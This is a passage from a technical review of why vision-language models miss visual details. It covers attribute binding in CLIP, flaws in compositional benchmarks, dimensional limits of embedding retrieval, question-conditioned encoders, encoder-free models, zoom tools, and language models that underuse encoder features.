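The gains on spatial relations are large for a network trained on only about 20,000 to 30,000 examples, but they depend heavily on the special rows. On the staged photographs, a version trained on synthetic images scored 62.6% with these rows and 48.6% without them. The method did much worse at naming flowers, where accuracy fell from 67.7% to 43.7%. It also struggled with natural sentences. On captions with two nouns swapped, it scored 63.8%, compared with CLIP's 60.2%, even after a language model simplified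 the wording.

A map of similarities between words and image patches doesn't guarantee that attributes are bound to the right objects either. *BindCLIP* (2026) examines a simpler method that finds the best-matching patch for each word and pools the results. Every version scored below ordinary CLIP on SugarCrepe, a test of altered captions. Given the caption "a blue cube and a red sphere" and a picture of a red cube and a blue sphere, this method can match "blue" to the sphere and "cube" to the cube and produce a high score. It measures only whether each word matches something in the picture, so, like a bag of words, it ignores which words belong together. *BindCLIP* adds a mechanism for assigning words to regions, but this raised the number of correctly matched pairs only from 4 to 17 out of 410 on a test using pairs of pictures that showed the same objects in different arrangements.

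### Tests that text alone could solve

The first widely used binding tests appeared in 2022. Winoground pairs captions that contain the same words in a different order, such as "a mug on a book" and "a book on a mug", and tests whether a model can match them with pictures. Some items require more than binding, so a low score is hard to interpret. ARO (attribution, relation and order) alters a correct caption by swapping two attributes, swapping the two things in a relation, or shuffling the words.

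Shuffled captions are often ungrammatical, so a program can reject "grass a the on dog" without seeing the picture. A high score on these items may therefore show only that the text encoder has learned grammar. Swapped relations can have a similar flaw, since "a bicycle rides a man" is implausible whatever the photograph shows. SugarCrepe was designed in 2023 to avoid these flaws, using wrong captions that replace, add or swap something but remain fluent and sensible.

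The difference is visible in results that Koishigarina and colleagues report for CLIP and NegCLIP, a version fine-tuned with rearranged captions as wrong answers.

| Test | Change to the caption | CLIP (%) | NegCLIP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARO | Two attributes exchanged | 63 | 71 |
| ARO | Two things in a relation exchanged | 63 | 81 |
| ARO | Words shuffled, Flickr captions | 60 | 91 |
| ARO | Words shuffled, COCO captions | 48 | 86 |
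| SugarCrepe | Something replaced | 80 | 85 |
| SugarCrepe | Something added | 73 | 87 |
| SugarCrepe | Two things exchanged | 62 | 75 |

On ARO, NegCLIP improved most on shuffled words, by 31 and 38 points, and by only 8 on exchanged attributes. Averaging these scores would greatly overstate its progress on binding. Its 13-point gain on SugarCrepe's exchanges is better evidence that the fine-tuning helped, though the model still got a quarter of those items wrong.

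Training on rearranged captions can also make a model worse at recognizing paraphrases, because it can learn to treat any change in wording as a likely error. *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026) reports that models trained this way often do considerably worse on SugarCrepe++, a later version of SugarCrepe that also tests whether a model accepts a paraphrase of the right caption. The paper instead trains a model, C²LIP, to represent individual concepts. It reports that C²LIP binds attributes better on average than earlier methods of this kind and is competitive with larger models such as SigLIP2.

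Newer general-purpose encoders haven't solved the problem. Lo measured how far apart 18 text encoders place captions like "a red car and a blue dog" and "a blue car and a red dog". For any picture, the two captions' scores can differ by at most this distance. It averages 0.24 for a small CLIP model, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.97. SigLIP2 reaches 0.30, the same as its predecessor SigLIP. *CompoSET* (2026) tests models with about 22 edits to each scene's caption, so it can compare kinds of edit on the same picture. Models could still partly detect whether an attribute was present, but their ability to match it to the right object collapsed.

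### Pictures that CLIP confuses

Caption tests reveal little about visual details that captions seldom mention. In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024) looked for such details by searching two large image collections for pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without text. CLIP gives the two pictures in such a pair nearly the same embedding, while DINOv2 gives them quite different ones. The researchers then wrote a question about a visible difference they found in each pair, such as which way a dog is facing.

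The resulting test, MMVP, has 150 pairs and 300 questions. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers correctly for both pictures, so guessing yields 25%. People answered 95.7% of the individual questions correctly, which would be about 92% of the pairs if their mistakes were independent. In January 2024, every vision-language model tested except GPT-4V and Google's Gemini scored below 25%, and GPT-4V was more than 50 points behind people.

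Tong and colleagues also turned the questions into captions, sorted them into nine types with 15 pairs each, and tested CLIP-style models directly.

| Encoder | Parameters (millions) | All types (%) | Colour and appearance (%) | Orientation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP | 428 | 19.3 | 53.3 | 13.3 |
| SigLIP | 877 | 37.8 | 66.7 | 26.7 |
| DFN | 986 | 39.3 | 66.7 | 20.0 |
| EVA02 | 5,045 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 13.3 |

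OpenAI's model comes last partly because the researchers chose pairs that it confused, so the table exaggerates the other models' lead. The more informative result is that none of the others did well on orientation, even with twelve times as many parameters. Higher resolution didn't help either. SigLIP's score fell from 37.8% to 37.0% with larger images. Each type has only 15 pairs, so one pair is worth almost seven points and small differences within a column mean little.

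The vision-language models LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP tended to fail on the same types as CLIP, with a correlation above 0.7 for each. Both use a CLIP-style encoder, which is a plausible source of the errors. But they receive many visual tokens from it instead of the single embedding, and the correlations are based on only nine types. Some questions may also be harder for any model. Tong and colleagues got better answers from LLaVA by adding DINOv2's features, which is stronger evidence that CLIP's features were missing something.

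The best vision-language models have improved a lot since then, but Rasheed and colleagues' 2026 results come from other tests, so they don't show how many of the original pairs these models still get wrong.

### Limits on search results

Single embeddings are still attractive for search, because a library can compute one vector per item in advance and compare each new query with all of them. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) identifies a different limit on this kind of search. Its experiments use only text, but the mathematics applies to any search, including image search, that ranks items by the dot product of unit vectors.

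Suppose a collection has n documents and a search should return the k relevant ones. Different queries may call for different sets, and there are C(n, k) possible sets of size k. Weller and colleagues require every relevant document to score at least 2γ higher than every irrelevant one, so that small errors don't upset the ranking. Two queries that call for different sets must then be at least 2γ apart. Only so many points fit on a sphere at that spacing, which limits the number of sets:

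C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d, and so d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

where d is the number of coordinates. With a million documents and γ = 0.1, returning every possible pair requires at least 12 coordinates, every set of ten at least 52, and every set of a thousand at least 3,296. The largest embeddings in research have about 4,096, and web-scale search often uses fewer than 1,000.

Real needs are higher than these minimum requirements. Weller and colleagues adjusted vectors freely to fit the right answers, without having to interpret any language, and recorded how many documents the vectors could handle before some pair became impossible to return. Extrapolating the trend to 512 coordinates suggests a limit of about 500,000 documents, although the experiments used much smaller vectors.

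LIMIT is a deliberately easy test in which short documents list things that people like. Each query, such as "Who likes apples?", has two right documents. Among 50,000 documents, leading embedding models struggled to place even 20% of the right ones in their first hundred results. With only 46 documents, the best model placed fewer than 60% of the right ones in its first two results. As with binding, the models fell far short of what their vectors could in principle hold. Twelve coordinates were enough for the smaller test when the vectors were adjusted freely, and these models had at least 1,024, so a shortage of coordinates can't fully explain their failure on that test. Training on similar examples barely helped.

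A lack of dimensions doesn't explain the failure with the red cube and blue sphere either. Lo cites a proof that 512 coordinates are enough to rank present objects above absent ones in every scene of up to 256 objects, and to separate swapped captions.

The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro answered every query in LIMIT correctly when it read all 46 documents together with the queries. A model that reads the query and documents together can compare them in detail, but it must repeat the work for each query. *CompoSET* makes the same point about pictures. Its checks on the strongest models took four calls per item, and a library could not prepare the answers in advance. Search systems commonly compromise by using embeddings to draw up a shortlist and a slower model to reorder it. The slower model can't recover a picture that the embedding leaves off the shortlist, but this approach should work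 well for the coloured shapes, since both pictures score almost equally high and will probably both make the list.

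## Encoding an image before the question is known

Most vision-language models, like search systems that use embeddings, process an image before they take the question into account. They keep far more detail than a single embedding does, because the language model receives a visual token for every patch. But the tokens for a photograph of a kitchen are the same whether someone asks about the mugs, the shadows or the time on the wall clock. If the encoder drops a detail, the language model can't recover it.

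### The cost of one encoding for every question

Let Z stand for the visual tokens, which the encoder computes from the image X alone. The conditional mutual information I(Y; X | Q) measures how much the image reveals about the answer Y to someone who already knows the question Q. The data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits what survives the encoding:

I(Y; Z | Q) ≤ I(Y; X | Q)

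The chain rule for information gives the exact size of the loss, by counting the information in the image and the tokens together in two ways:

I(Y; X | Q) + I(Y; Z | X, Q) = I(Y; Z | Q) + I(Y; X | Z, Q)

Anyone who has the image could compute the tokens from it, so the tokens add nothing and I(Y; Z | X, Q) is zero. This leaves

I(Y; X | Q) − I(Y; Z | Q) = I(Y; X | Z, Q)

The right-hand side is the additional information the image provides about the answer once the tokens are known. It is never negative, which proves the inequality. Its size depends on the questions, so although training reduces it for the questions in the training data, a question shift can increase it again even if the images and encoder stay the same.

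Suppose every picture has eight independent yes-or-no attributes, such as whether a mug is blue or its handle points left, and each is true of half the pictures. The training questions cover only four of them, and the encoder keeps only those four.

| Questions | Information in the image (bits) | Information in the tokens (bits) | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the four kept attributes | 1 | 1 | 100% |
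| About the four dropped attributes | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| An even mix | 1 | 0.5 | 75% |

A test made of familiar questions would give this model a perfect score. On the dropped attributes, even the largest language model could only guess. An encoder that read the question first would score 100% on all eight while passing on a single bit, the attribute that the question asks about. (The inequality holds for such an encoder too, but it can discard different details for different questions.)

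Four bits could also cover all eight attributes imperfectly. With an error-correcting code, the model could answer every question with about 83% accuracy, which beats 75% on the even mix. But when the training questions cover only four attributes, training doesn't favor this code, because it would lower the model's perfect accuracy on those four.

Real encoders have more room than this. LLaVA-1.5's encoder replaces the 588 colour values of each patch with 1,024 numbers, so its output has room for everything in the resized picture. Details probably go missing because training didn't reward the encoder for keeping them in a form the language model can use.

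### What to keep for later tasks

Nobody can train an encoder on every future question, but it may be possible to describe what those questions have in common. Dubois, Ullrich and colleagues (2021), in *Lossy Compression for Lossless Prediction*, calculated how much an encoder must keep to serve a whole family of later tasks. They define the family by the changes that its tasks ignore. For example, making a photograph slightly brighter rarely changes the name of the object in it. Two images are equivalent if they differ only in ways that every task in the family ignores, and a function M, called a maximal invariant, labels the groups of equivalent images:

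M(x) = M(x′) exactly when x and x′ are equivalent

Predicting M(X) is the hardest task in the family, because it requires every distinction that any of the tasks could need. An encoder that can do this can serve them all, so

minimum number of bits = H(M(X)) − δ

where H is the entropy, a measure of how many bits it takes to record M(X), and δ is the largest increase in prediction loss that the designer accepts on any task. (If δ is larger than H, the minimum is zero.) In the example above, M(X) is the full list of eight attributes, so an encoder needs eight bits to lose nothing. One that keeps four loses four bits on the hardest task, naming all eight attributes at once, and at most one bit on any single yes-or-no question.

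The savings can be very large when the family is narrow. In an example from Dubois and colleagues, recording 1,000 coin flips in order takes 1,000 bits, but recording the number of heads takes only about six. The count is enough to answer every question that ignores the order, but it is almost no help in answering whether the tenth flip was heads, a question outside the family.

Dubois and colleagues also built an image compressor that used over 1,000 times fewer bits than JPEG on ImageNet without reducing classification accuracy. It relies on the idea that tasks can treat an image and its caption as equivalent. This works well for ImageNet labels because captions usually name the object. But a photograph of two mugs and one of three can both have the caption "mugs on a table", so a compressor built this way can discard the number of mugs. CLIP-style training creates a similar family of tasks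 without anyone defining it.

In theory, a contrastive loss can preserve everything in M(X), but the proof assumes unlimited data and unlimited wrong options to compare with each right one. The theorem also covers only the amount of information preserved, not how easily a language model can read the answer from it.

### Image tokens and the order of the prompt

Causal attention usually prevents the language model from adapting the image tokens to the question after the encoder has finished. In most language models, each token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it. If the image comes first, the question's tokens can draw on the image tokens but can't change how any layer represents them.

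Putting the question first removes this obstacle. Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, compared the two orders and measured how similar the image tokens inside the language model were to those for the image alone. With the question last, the average cosine similarity was 0.91, and the small difference came from the system prompt, a standard text at the start. With the question first, the average fell to 0.86, and some patches were as low as 0.62. In one example, the question was whether an adult was chasing a child. They translated each patch's vector into the closest word, and "boy" and "running" became "ahead" and "chase" when the question came first.

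The accuracy scores are therefore surprising. NaturalBench tests models on questions about photographs, and under its strictest score, a model gets credit only if it gets a whole group of related items right.

| Model | Question first (%) | Question last (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 27.0 | 35.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 10.2 | 27.7 |
| InternVL3-8B | 27.6 | 35.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.0 | 12.3 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 23.2 | 22.6 |

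Four of the five models did worse with the question first, and LLaVA-1.5 answered "Yes" to everything. Abhinandan and colleagues attribute this to the hundreds of image tokens that then separate the question from the answer. To test this explanation on Qwen3-VL, they blocked direct attention from the answer to the question. This lowered accuracy by 5.6 points when the question came last but made almost no difference when it came first, so the model was barely using that direct link in the question-first order. Blocking direct attention from the answer to the image didn't change accuracy at all when the question came last, presumably because the question tokens already contained the image information needed for the answer.

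One remedy is to write the question both before and after the image, which recovers most of the loss and adds only a line of text. Repeating the image as well lets every patch in the second copy draw on the whole first copy. On Winoground, the best of these repeated prompts beat the better of the two ordinary orders, image first or question first, by up to 19 points. But repeating the image doubles the number of visual tokens, and neither method changes the encoder's output, so any detail the encoder dropped is still missing.

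### How earlier questions help later ones

People often ask several questions about one image, as when a clerk extracts ten fields from a form. *Read Together, Answer Apart* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it helps to put all the questions in one prompt. The study ran 22 open models on 1,597 questions about 100 detailed scenes, with up to 16 questions per scene, and compared each answer with the same model's answer when the question was asked alone.

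Changes in total score looked erratic, ranging from a 12.0-point loss to a 6.3-point gain, but every model corrected between 15.4% and 29.8% of the errors it had made when asked one question at a time. The models differed much more in how many of their previously correct answers they got wrong, with 30.8% for one of the weakest models compared with 4.7% for one of the strongest.

Some of these corrections have nothing to do with the scene. Earlier questions can't help the model answer the first question in a prompt, yet 11.1% of the errors on it disappeared when other questions followed. Guo and colleagues therefore also put unrelated questions of similar length before the question being tested.

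| Earlier questions in the prompt | Errors corrected (%) | Right answers spoiled (%) |
|---|---|---|
| About the same image | 22.3 | 14.4 |
| About text only, such as arithmetic | 15.7 | 15.6 |
| About a different image | 13.7 | 28.3 |

About 6.6 points of the 22.3% thus seem to depend on the questions being about the same scene. This benefit grew with the number of earlier questions, even for objects in parts of the picture that no earlier question had covered.

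The image tokens stay the same because they precede all the questions. The help must come through the tokens of the earlier questions, which attend to the image and which later questions can attend to in turn. To check this, Guo and colleagues blocked the earlier questions from attending to the image but left their words visible. Accuracy fell in all 14 models that allowed this test, by 1.77 points overall, and about a quarter of the corrected answers became wrong again. In each model, asking other questions first also made a later question attend more to its own target.

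If a model corrects an answer by processing the same visual tokens differently, the tokens probably contained the information it needed, so one-pass encoding probably didn't cause the error.

Part of the harm from other questions arose later, while the model was writing its answers. Guo and colleagues let a model read all the questions together, then hid every question except the relevant one as it wrote each answer. Across the 14 models, this cut the number of spoiled answers from 2,028 to 1,686, so most of the harm remained. Overall accuracy rose from 60.2% to 62.0%, and 12 of the models improved, but asking each question separately scored 62.8%. Hiding the questions avoids processing the image repeatedly, but it requires access to the model's attention mask, which most commercial systems don't provide. Asking questions separately is usually better when accuracy is the only concern and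 the extra processing is acceptable.

### Encoders that read the question

A more direct repair is to give the question to the encoder. Han, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AdaLoop*, did this while leaving the encoder's original weights alone. Their system runs the first layers once, sends the result through a group of middle layers up to three times, and then runs the remaining layers. On each pass, a small added network adjusts the repeated layers to suit the question:

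h ← h + (1 + α) · f((1 + γ) · norm(h) + β)

Here h is the current state of the visual tokens, f is one of the encoder's existing operations, and norm rescales its input to a standard range. The added network computes α, β and γ from the question, and if all three are zero, the layer works as it did originally. After each pass the language model drafts an answer, and the process stops early if two drafts in a row match.

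The researchers trained and tested the system on VisRO, their own set of computer-generated puzzles, which includes mazes, metro maps and counting tasks. Some test puzzles resembled those in the training data, while others were harder or looked different.

| Model and test | Ordinary fine-tuning (%) | Question-adjusted, one pass (%) | Question-adjusted, repeated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, familiar puzzles | 49.9 | 60.0 | 64.6 |
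| PaliGemma 2-3B, familiar puzzles | 62.6 | 72.4 | 75.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, familiar puzzles | 50.4 | 57.7 | 61.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, shifted puzzles | 23.9 | 30.2 | 32.4 |
| PaliGemma 2-3B, shifted puzzles | 31.5 | 40.0 | 43.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, shifted puzzles | 24.8 | 29.6 | 31.1 |

The question accounts for less of this gain than the table suggests. When Han and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL the same adjustable layers but used the same setting for every question, a single pass scored 57.8%. Adjusting the layers to each question raised that by 2.2 points, or by 3.7 points with repeated passes. Most of the improvement over ordinary fine-tuning came from adapting the encoder at all. One possible reason the question adds so little is that a picture of a maze makes it nearly obvious what the question will be about. Repeating the layers without adjusting them raised accuracy by only one point.

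Three passes take about 1.3 times the computation of one if the model answers only at the end, and about 2.2 times if it also writes drafts. Training can take 2.9 times as much per step. A one-pass version of Qwen2.5-VL, trained for longer to use about the same total computation, scored 49.9% across familiar and shifted puzzles, slightly better than the 48.5% for the version with repeated passes. But it had lost some general ability, scoring 71.6% on MMBench, a broad test of questions about images, against 75.5% for the version with repeated passes.

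The best commercial systems did even better without this training. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 86.1%, GPT-6 Astra 82.2% and Claude Opus 5.5 62.8% on a tenth of the familiar puzzles, without tools. On the shifted puzzles, Gemini 4 Argon fell to 74.7% and GPT-6 Astra to 71.4%, whereas the repeated version of Qwen2.5-VL lost half its accuracy. Training a small encoder to look again evidently didn't give it a skill that held up on harder puzzles. The scores don't show whether the commercial systems did better because of better encoders, more training or longer reasoning.

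Ye, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Loop to Look Better*, tested a similar design, LoopLook, on more ordinary images. It repeats the encoder's middle-to-late layers up to four times, adjusting them to the question and to what has been computed so far. A learned gate determines when to stop, and each final visual token is a weighted mix of its versions from the different passes. The researchers trained LoopLook on 100,000 examples without changing the language model.

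| Model | Average of eight tests, before (%) | Average, with LoopLook (%) | BabyVision, before (%) | BabyVision, with LoopLook (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 59.3 | 63.9 | 14.9 | 18.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 63.3 | 65.6 | 17.8 | 14.4 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 62.1 | 65.3 | 14.9 | 19.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 45.2 | 48.5 | 10.8 | 17.0 |

The averages improved for all four models, but Qwen3-VL-4B got about 13 fewer BabyVision questions right. LoopLook adds little computation, because the encoder accounts for only a small part of the total. It lengthened the wait for the first word by 5.1% to 6.5% and left the total time for a 64-token answer almost the same.

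Giving the encoder the question helped more here than in the puzzle experiments. On three of the tests, the full version of Qwen2.5-VL-3B averaged 68.5%. Removing the question lowered the average to 63.8%, and removing the repeated passes lowered it to 64.1%. Longer ordinary fine-tuning reached 63.7%. An everyday photograph can come with almost any question, so the encoder has more to gain from knowing the question in advance.

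Ye and colleagues also shrank the images. At the lowest resolution, LoopLook scored 54.9% on MMStar, a general test, while an ordinary single pass scored 48.6%. Even at the highest resolution, the single pass reached only 54.6%. Processing can't restore lost pixels, so the small images must have held much information that a single pass failed to extract. But some of the difference may come from the extra training.

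### Models without a separate encoder

Another approach removes the encoder. The language model receives each image patch after one matrix multiplication and processes the image in its own layers. The question's tokens can attend to the patches from the first layer on, so no caption-trained encoder has discarded information first. With causal attention, image tokens that precede the question still can't attend to it. But because the same training shapes every layer that processes the image, questions about images in the training data can influence all of them.

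Ge, Li and Qiu (2026), in *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?*, measured what such a model gets from an image. They score the same text three times, with the real image, with its patches shuffled, and with a plain grey image. The loss L is the average of −log p over the pieces of text, where p is the probability that the model gives to the right piece. Visual information gain is the increase in loss when grey replaces the real image, and it has two parts:

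L_grey − L_real = (L_grey − L_shuffled) + (L_shuffled − L_real)

The first bracket measures what the model gets from the patches in any order, such as colours and textures. The second, called layout information, measures what it gets from their arrangement, which it needs for reading. For pictures of documents, a model with 323 million parameters had these losses after training on 40 billion tokens:

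| Image | Loss without an encoder | Loss with a SigLIP 2 encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Plain grey | 1.62 | 1.75 |
| Patches shuffled | 1.58 | 1.62 |
| Real | 1.52 | 0.92 |

The encoder helped only when the patches were in order. It gave the model 0.70 units of layout information, which roughly doubles the probability of each correct piece of text (e^0.70 ≈ 2). Without the encoder, the model had 0.064 units, which raises that probability by about 7%. The effect was just as clear when the model had to read digits from a document. Seeing the image raised accuracy from 62.4% to 89.9% with the encoder, and by at most 3.4 points without it.

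This weakness would not have been visible from the loss alone. During training, the encoder-free model's loss on documents fell from 2.35 to 1.52, but the image never accounted for more than 0.11 of the loss. Nearly all the progress came from learning what such text usually contains. Ge and colleagues tried showing the model about twice as much document text, cutting the image into smaller patches and adding an encoder with random starting weights, but the model still did not learn to read, which shows that the ready-made encoder helped because of its earlier training.

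With enough training, encoder-free models do catch up. On the same documents, the public models Gemma 4 12B, NEO and Mono-InternVL had between 0.53 and 0.76 units of layout information, while recent models with encoders had between 0.65 and 0.82. The smallest Mono-InternVL rose from 0.27 after its first training stage to 0.72 at the end. But NEO and Mono-InternVL started from trained language models and used at least several hundred million image-text examples, compared with fewer than 20 million in the experiments by Ge and colleagues. A company that avoids a fixed encoder must therefore do the visual training elsewhere. The measurements use familiar kinds of text, so they don't show that encoder-free models cope better with unfamiliar questions.

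### Cropping, zooming and tools

A system can also run the same encoder on a new view of the image. The label in the phone picture at the start is 96 pixels wide, but it shrinks to 8 pixels when the software scales the whole photograph down to 336 pixels. If the system instead crops a 336-pixel square around the label from the original file, the label keeps its 96 pixels and is nearly seven patches wide. The crop depends on the question, so the new tokens do too, even though the encoder receives only the image.

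Finding the right place to crop is the hard part, because the label may be invisible in the small version. V* (Wu and Xie, 2023) uses a language model to direct the search. If the system can't answer immediately, it looks for the missing object using common sense and clues in the scene, much as a person looks for a cup near the kettle. It then gives the answering model tokens for both the regions it found and the whole image. Each extra view takes time and adds tokens, even if the system looked in the wrong place.

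Current systems still benefit from this kind of help, as Kimi K3 did on BabyVision when it could zoom in. Rasheed and colleagues found that tools improved GPT-6 Astra's results on counting, on charts and documents, and on locating findings in medical images. To count objects, for example, the system marks each one and then counts the marks. Runs with tools cost 4% to 20% more than runs without them.

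More reasoning cost up to 13.22 times as much as the low setting, and some of the gains were small. It brought 2D spatial reasoning and 3D object detection up to the level of the reference models. Outlining objects also improved, but levelled off at higher settings.

These cost figures make tools look cheaper than they are because they use different baselines. The added cost of reasoning is measured from a low-effort run, while the added cost of tools is measured from a run that already uses very high effort. If that run costs ten times as much as a low-effort one, adding 20% for tools costs as much as two low-effort runs. The study doesn't report what tools would add at low effort, which many users would want to know.

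There is also a limit on what reasoning alone can do. If a model writes its reasoning R using only the visual tokens and the question, then

I(Y; Z, R | Q) = I(Y; Z | Q)

so a longer explanation can help the model use what the tokens contain but can't add to it. Ye and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL-3B on questions that often depend on a small detail. Asking it to reason step by step lowered its accuracy from 72.8% to 65.4%, while LoopLook raised it to 78.5%. The much stronger GPT-6 Astra did benefit from more reasoning on some tasks, so its tokens presumably held information there that a quick answer didn't use. A tool avoids the limit because it goes back to the original image.

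A system can also use a specialist model for part of a task. Rasheed and colleagues report that a dedicated model can greatly improve how well a general one locates objects in satellite images, and that depth models help it compare distances. The specialist has its own encoder, trained differently, so it can supply details that the general system's encoder never represents.

### When another look cannot help

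Looking at an image again doesn't help when the answer isn't in it. An object may be hidden or outside the frame, or a label may cover only six pixels in the original file. Enlarging that label won't make it more legible, and software that invents the missing detail can introduce errors, as when GPT-6 Astra's image model turned four bowling pins into five. A closer view of a milk carton also won't show which bin the local council requires for it.

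A second look with the same encoder can also repeat the first failure. In the example with eight attributes, the encoder would keep the same four every time. A crop helps only if it turns the task into one the encoder can do. An encoder that can't count may still recognise a single mug, so a system can crop the mugs one at a time and let a program add them up. But cropping can't make up for knowledge the model lacks. If a model can find a cell nucleus but hasn't learned to tell the types apart, a larger picture of the nucleus won't help.

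The system also has to detect when it needs another look. A system as overconfident as Gemini 3 Pro was on WorldVQA would seldom zoom in if it relied on its own confidence to decide when to. AdaLoop's stopping rule has a similar weakness, because a model that makes the same mistake twice in a row will stop and give the wrong answer.

Users can check some of this by cropping the picture to the relevant part and asking again. If the answer becomes correct, a zoom tool will probably help with similar pictures. If the model still fails on a crop that a person finds easy, the encoder may not represent the detail, the model may not recognize what the crop shows, or the language model may not use the visual information it receives.

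## Visual evidence that the language model does not use

When a VLM miscounts the mugs in a clear close-up, the encoder may have lost the count, or the language model may have failed to use visual tokens that contained it. Both faults produce the same wrong answer, but a better encoder may not fix the second. Researchers tell them apart by reading the answer from the encoder's output without the language model and comparing the result with the complete VLM's score.

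### Reading the answer from the encoder

Let A_read be the accuracy of the direct readout, A_VLM the accuracy of the VLM, and A_best the highest accuracy that any method could get from the same encoder output. The readout is one such method, so A_read can't exceed A_best, and

A_best − A_VLM ≥ A_read − A_VLM

If a readout of the encoder's vectors gets 80% and the VLM gets 30%, the VLM loses at least 50 percentage points after the encoder. A failed readout is much weaker evidence that the encoder lost the information, because a different readout might succeed on the same vectors.

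Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, made this comparison on six tasks that need no expert knowledge. They used four VLMs that combined the same language model, Vicuna, with different encoders. Training the VLMs had not changed the encoders, so any difference between the two scores arose later in the model.

In three of the tasks, one picture has a marked point, a second has four points labelled A to D, and the model has to find the match. The match may be the same spot in different light, the same part of another animal, or a part with the same function, such as a handle. For the readout, the researchers took the encoder's vector for the patch at each point and chose the most similar one:

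choice = the k that maximises cos(v_ref, v_k)

Only the depth task required training, for a small network that turned the encoder's vectors into distances. In the odd-one-out task, for example, the researchers needed no training and picked the picture whose embedding was least similar to the others.

| Task | Guessing (%) | DINOv2 readout (%) | VLM with DINOv2 (%) | CLIP readout (%) | VLM with CLIP (%) |
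|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same point in a changed scene | 25 | 81.9 | 17.0 | 53.2 | 18.1 |
| Same part of a similar object | 25 | 53.6 | 22.5 | 38.4 | 29.7 |
| Part with the same function | 25 | 41.1 | 15.5 | 29.5 | 17.1 |
| Nearer of two objects | 50 | 88.7 | 65.3 | 85.2 | 62.3 |
| Matching art style | 50 | 67.5 | 53.0 | 76.1 | 53.8 |
| Odd object out | 25–33 | 59.8 | 31.5 | 50.3 | 32.8 |

In the first row, DINOv2's vectors identify the right point 81.9% of the time, while the VLM that receives them does worse than guessing. With blank pictures, the VLMs got similar scores on several tasks and gave a similar spread of answers, so the real pictures seem to have had little influence.

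The comparison is somewhat unfair to the VLMs in the tasks with marked points. The researchers gave the readout the position of each point, whereas a VLM had to find the points and read their letters before comparing them. Some of the 65-point gap in the first row may come from that extra work. But the art-style and odd-one-out tasks have no marked points, and the VLMs still scored well below the readouts on them.

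Fu and colleagues then looked for where the information was lost. They repeated the readout at successive layers of the VLM, and it mostly still worked, apart from some sharp declines in the last layer. To test whether better prompts would help, they also trained up to ten extra vectors to go in front of the question, but these made little difference.

Finally, they fine-tuned the encoder, the connector and the language model separately, with 5,000 examples per task and the same number of adjustable parameters each time. Tuning the language model helped most on most tasks. It also increased attention to the marked points and made the answers less lopsided. The researchers measured lopsidedness with the total variation distance,

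TV = ½ Σ |p(a) − c(a)|

where p(a) is how often the model gives answer a, and c(a) is how often a is correct. For points in a changed scene, the distance was 0.49 before tuning, 0.50 after tuning the encoder and 0.12 after tuning the language model.

This is strong evidence that the language model was the weak part of these systems, but weaker evidence that it could easily have done better. A successful readout shows that the information is present, but the researchers who wrote it knew the task and chose the right operation for it. Training on ordinary questions about pictures may never have required the language model to compare two patches, whereas training on the 5,000 examples did.

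DINOv2 gave the best readout on five of the six tasks, but the VLM built on it was best on none of them. A developer who compares encoders only by testing finished VLMs could therefore reject the one with the most useful vectors. Fu and colleagues doubt that combining several encoders will fix such failures, although Tong and colleagues got better answers from LLaVA by adding DINOv2's features. The results are compatible if Tong's questions depended on details that CLIP had dropped.

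The language model can sometimes make up for weaker visual features, as Takishita, Gala and colleagues found in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* when they restricted how image patches could exchange information in three VLMs with CLIP-style encoders. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu et al., 2026) used attention in a VLM's deep layers to locate the relevant part of a picture, then highlighted that part. This raised accuracy in models from four families without any training. The VLMs had evidently located useful evidence but made too little use of it in their answers.

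### Visual features without a meaning

A language model can also fail because it never learned what a visual pattern means. Zhang, Li and colleagues, in *On the Out-Of-Distribution Generalization of Large Multimodal Models*, tested 15 models on 20 sets of images. Gemini 1.5 correctly classified 99.3% of the images in a set showing everyday objects in several visual styles. It scored 48.5% on a set of tissue images with two categories. Guessing would score 50% on that set, and a specialised method scores 94.8%.

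On skin images, Gemini 1.5 scored 57.1% and GPT-4 scored 48.7%, well above the 14.3% expected from guessing, although Zhang and colleagues describe all the medical and molecular results as near random. They considered three explanations for the remaining failures.

One possible explanation was that the models misunderstood the question. The researchers added background on the field and a description of each category to the prompt, which raised Gemini's average by only 1.4 points and lowered GPT-4's by 22.8. On three of the two-way choices, GPT-4 scored 6% or less, so it must often have given no usable answer. In a separate check, GPT-4o graded Gemini's and Qwen2-VL's answers to questions about the prompts, and both models averaged at least 9 out of 10 on every set of questions. The grading was generous, since GPT-2, a far weaker model, got as much as 6.7. Still, misunderstanding the prompt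 seems unlikely to explain most of the failures.

The encoders might also have missed the relevant features. To check, the researchers used labelled images to train linear probes, the same kind of simple classifier that found binding in CLIP's embeddings, on the encoders' output. The probes did much better than the VLMs, so the features could distinguish the categories.

That left the mapping from visual features to meaning, which Zhang and colleagues identify as the main obstacle. Similarly, a person who has never studied mushrooms can sort two species into separate piles without knowing which pile is poisonous.

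The argument works by elimination, but the probes' success doesn't show that the language model ignored information it could have used. The probes' labelled examples supplied the link between features and categories that the VLM lacked. Failure on Fu's matching tasks might show this, because those tasks require no special vocabulary. The check also covered only open models and CLIP, so it doesn't directly test the encoders inside Gemini or GPT-4.

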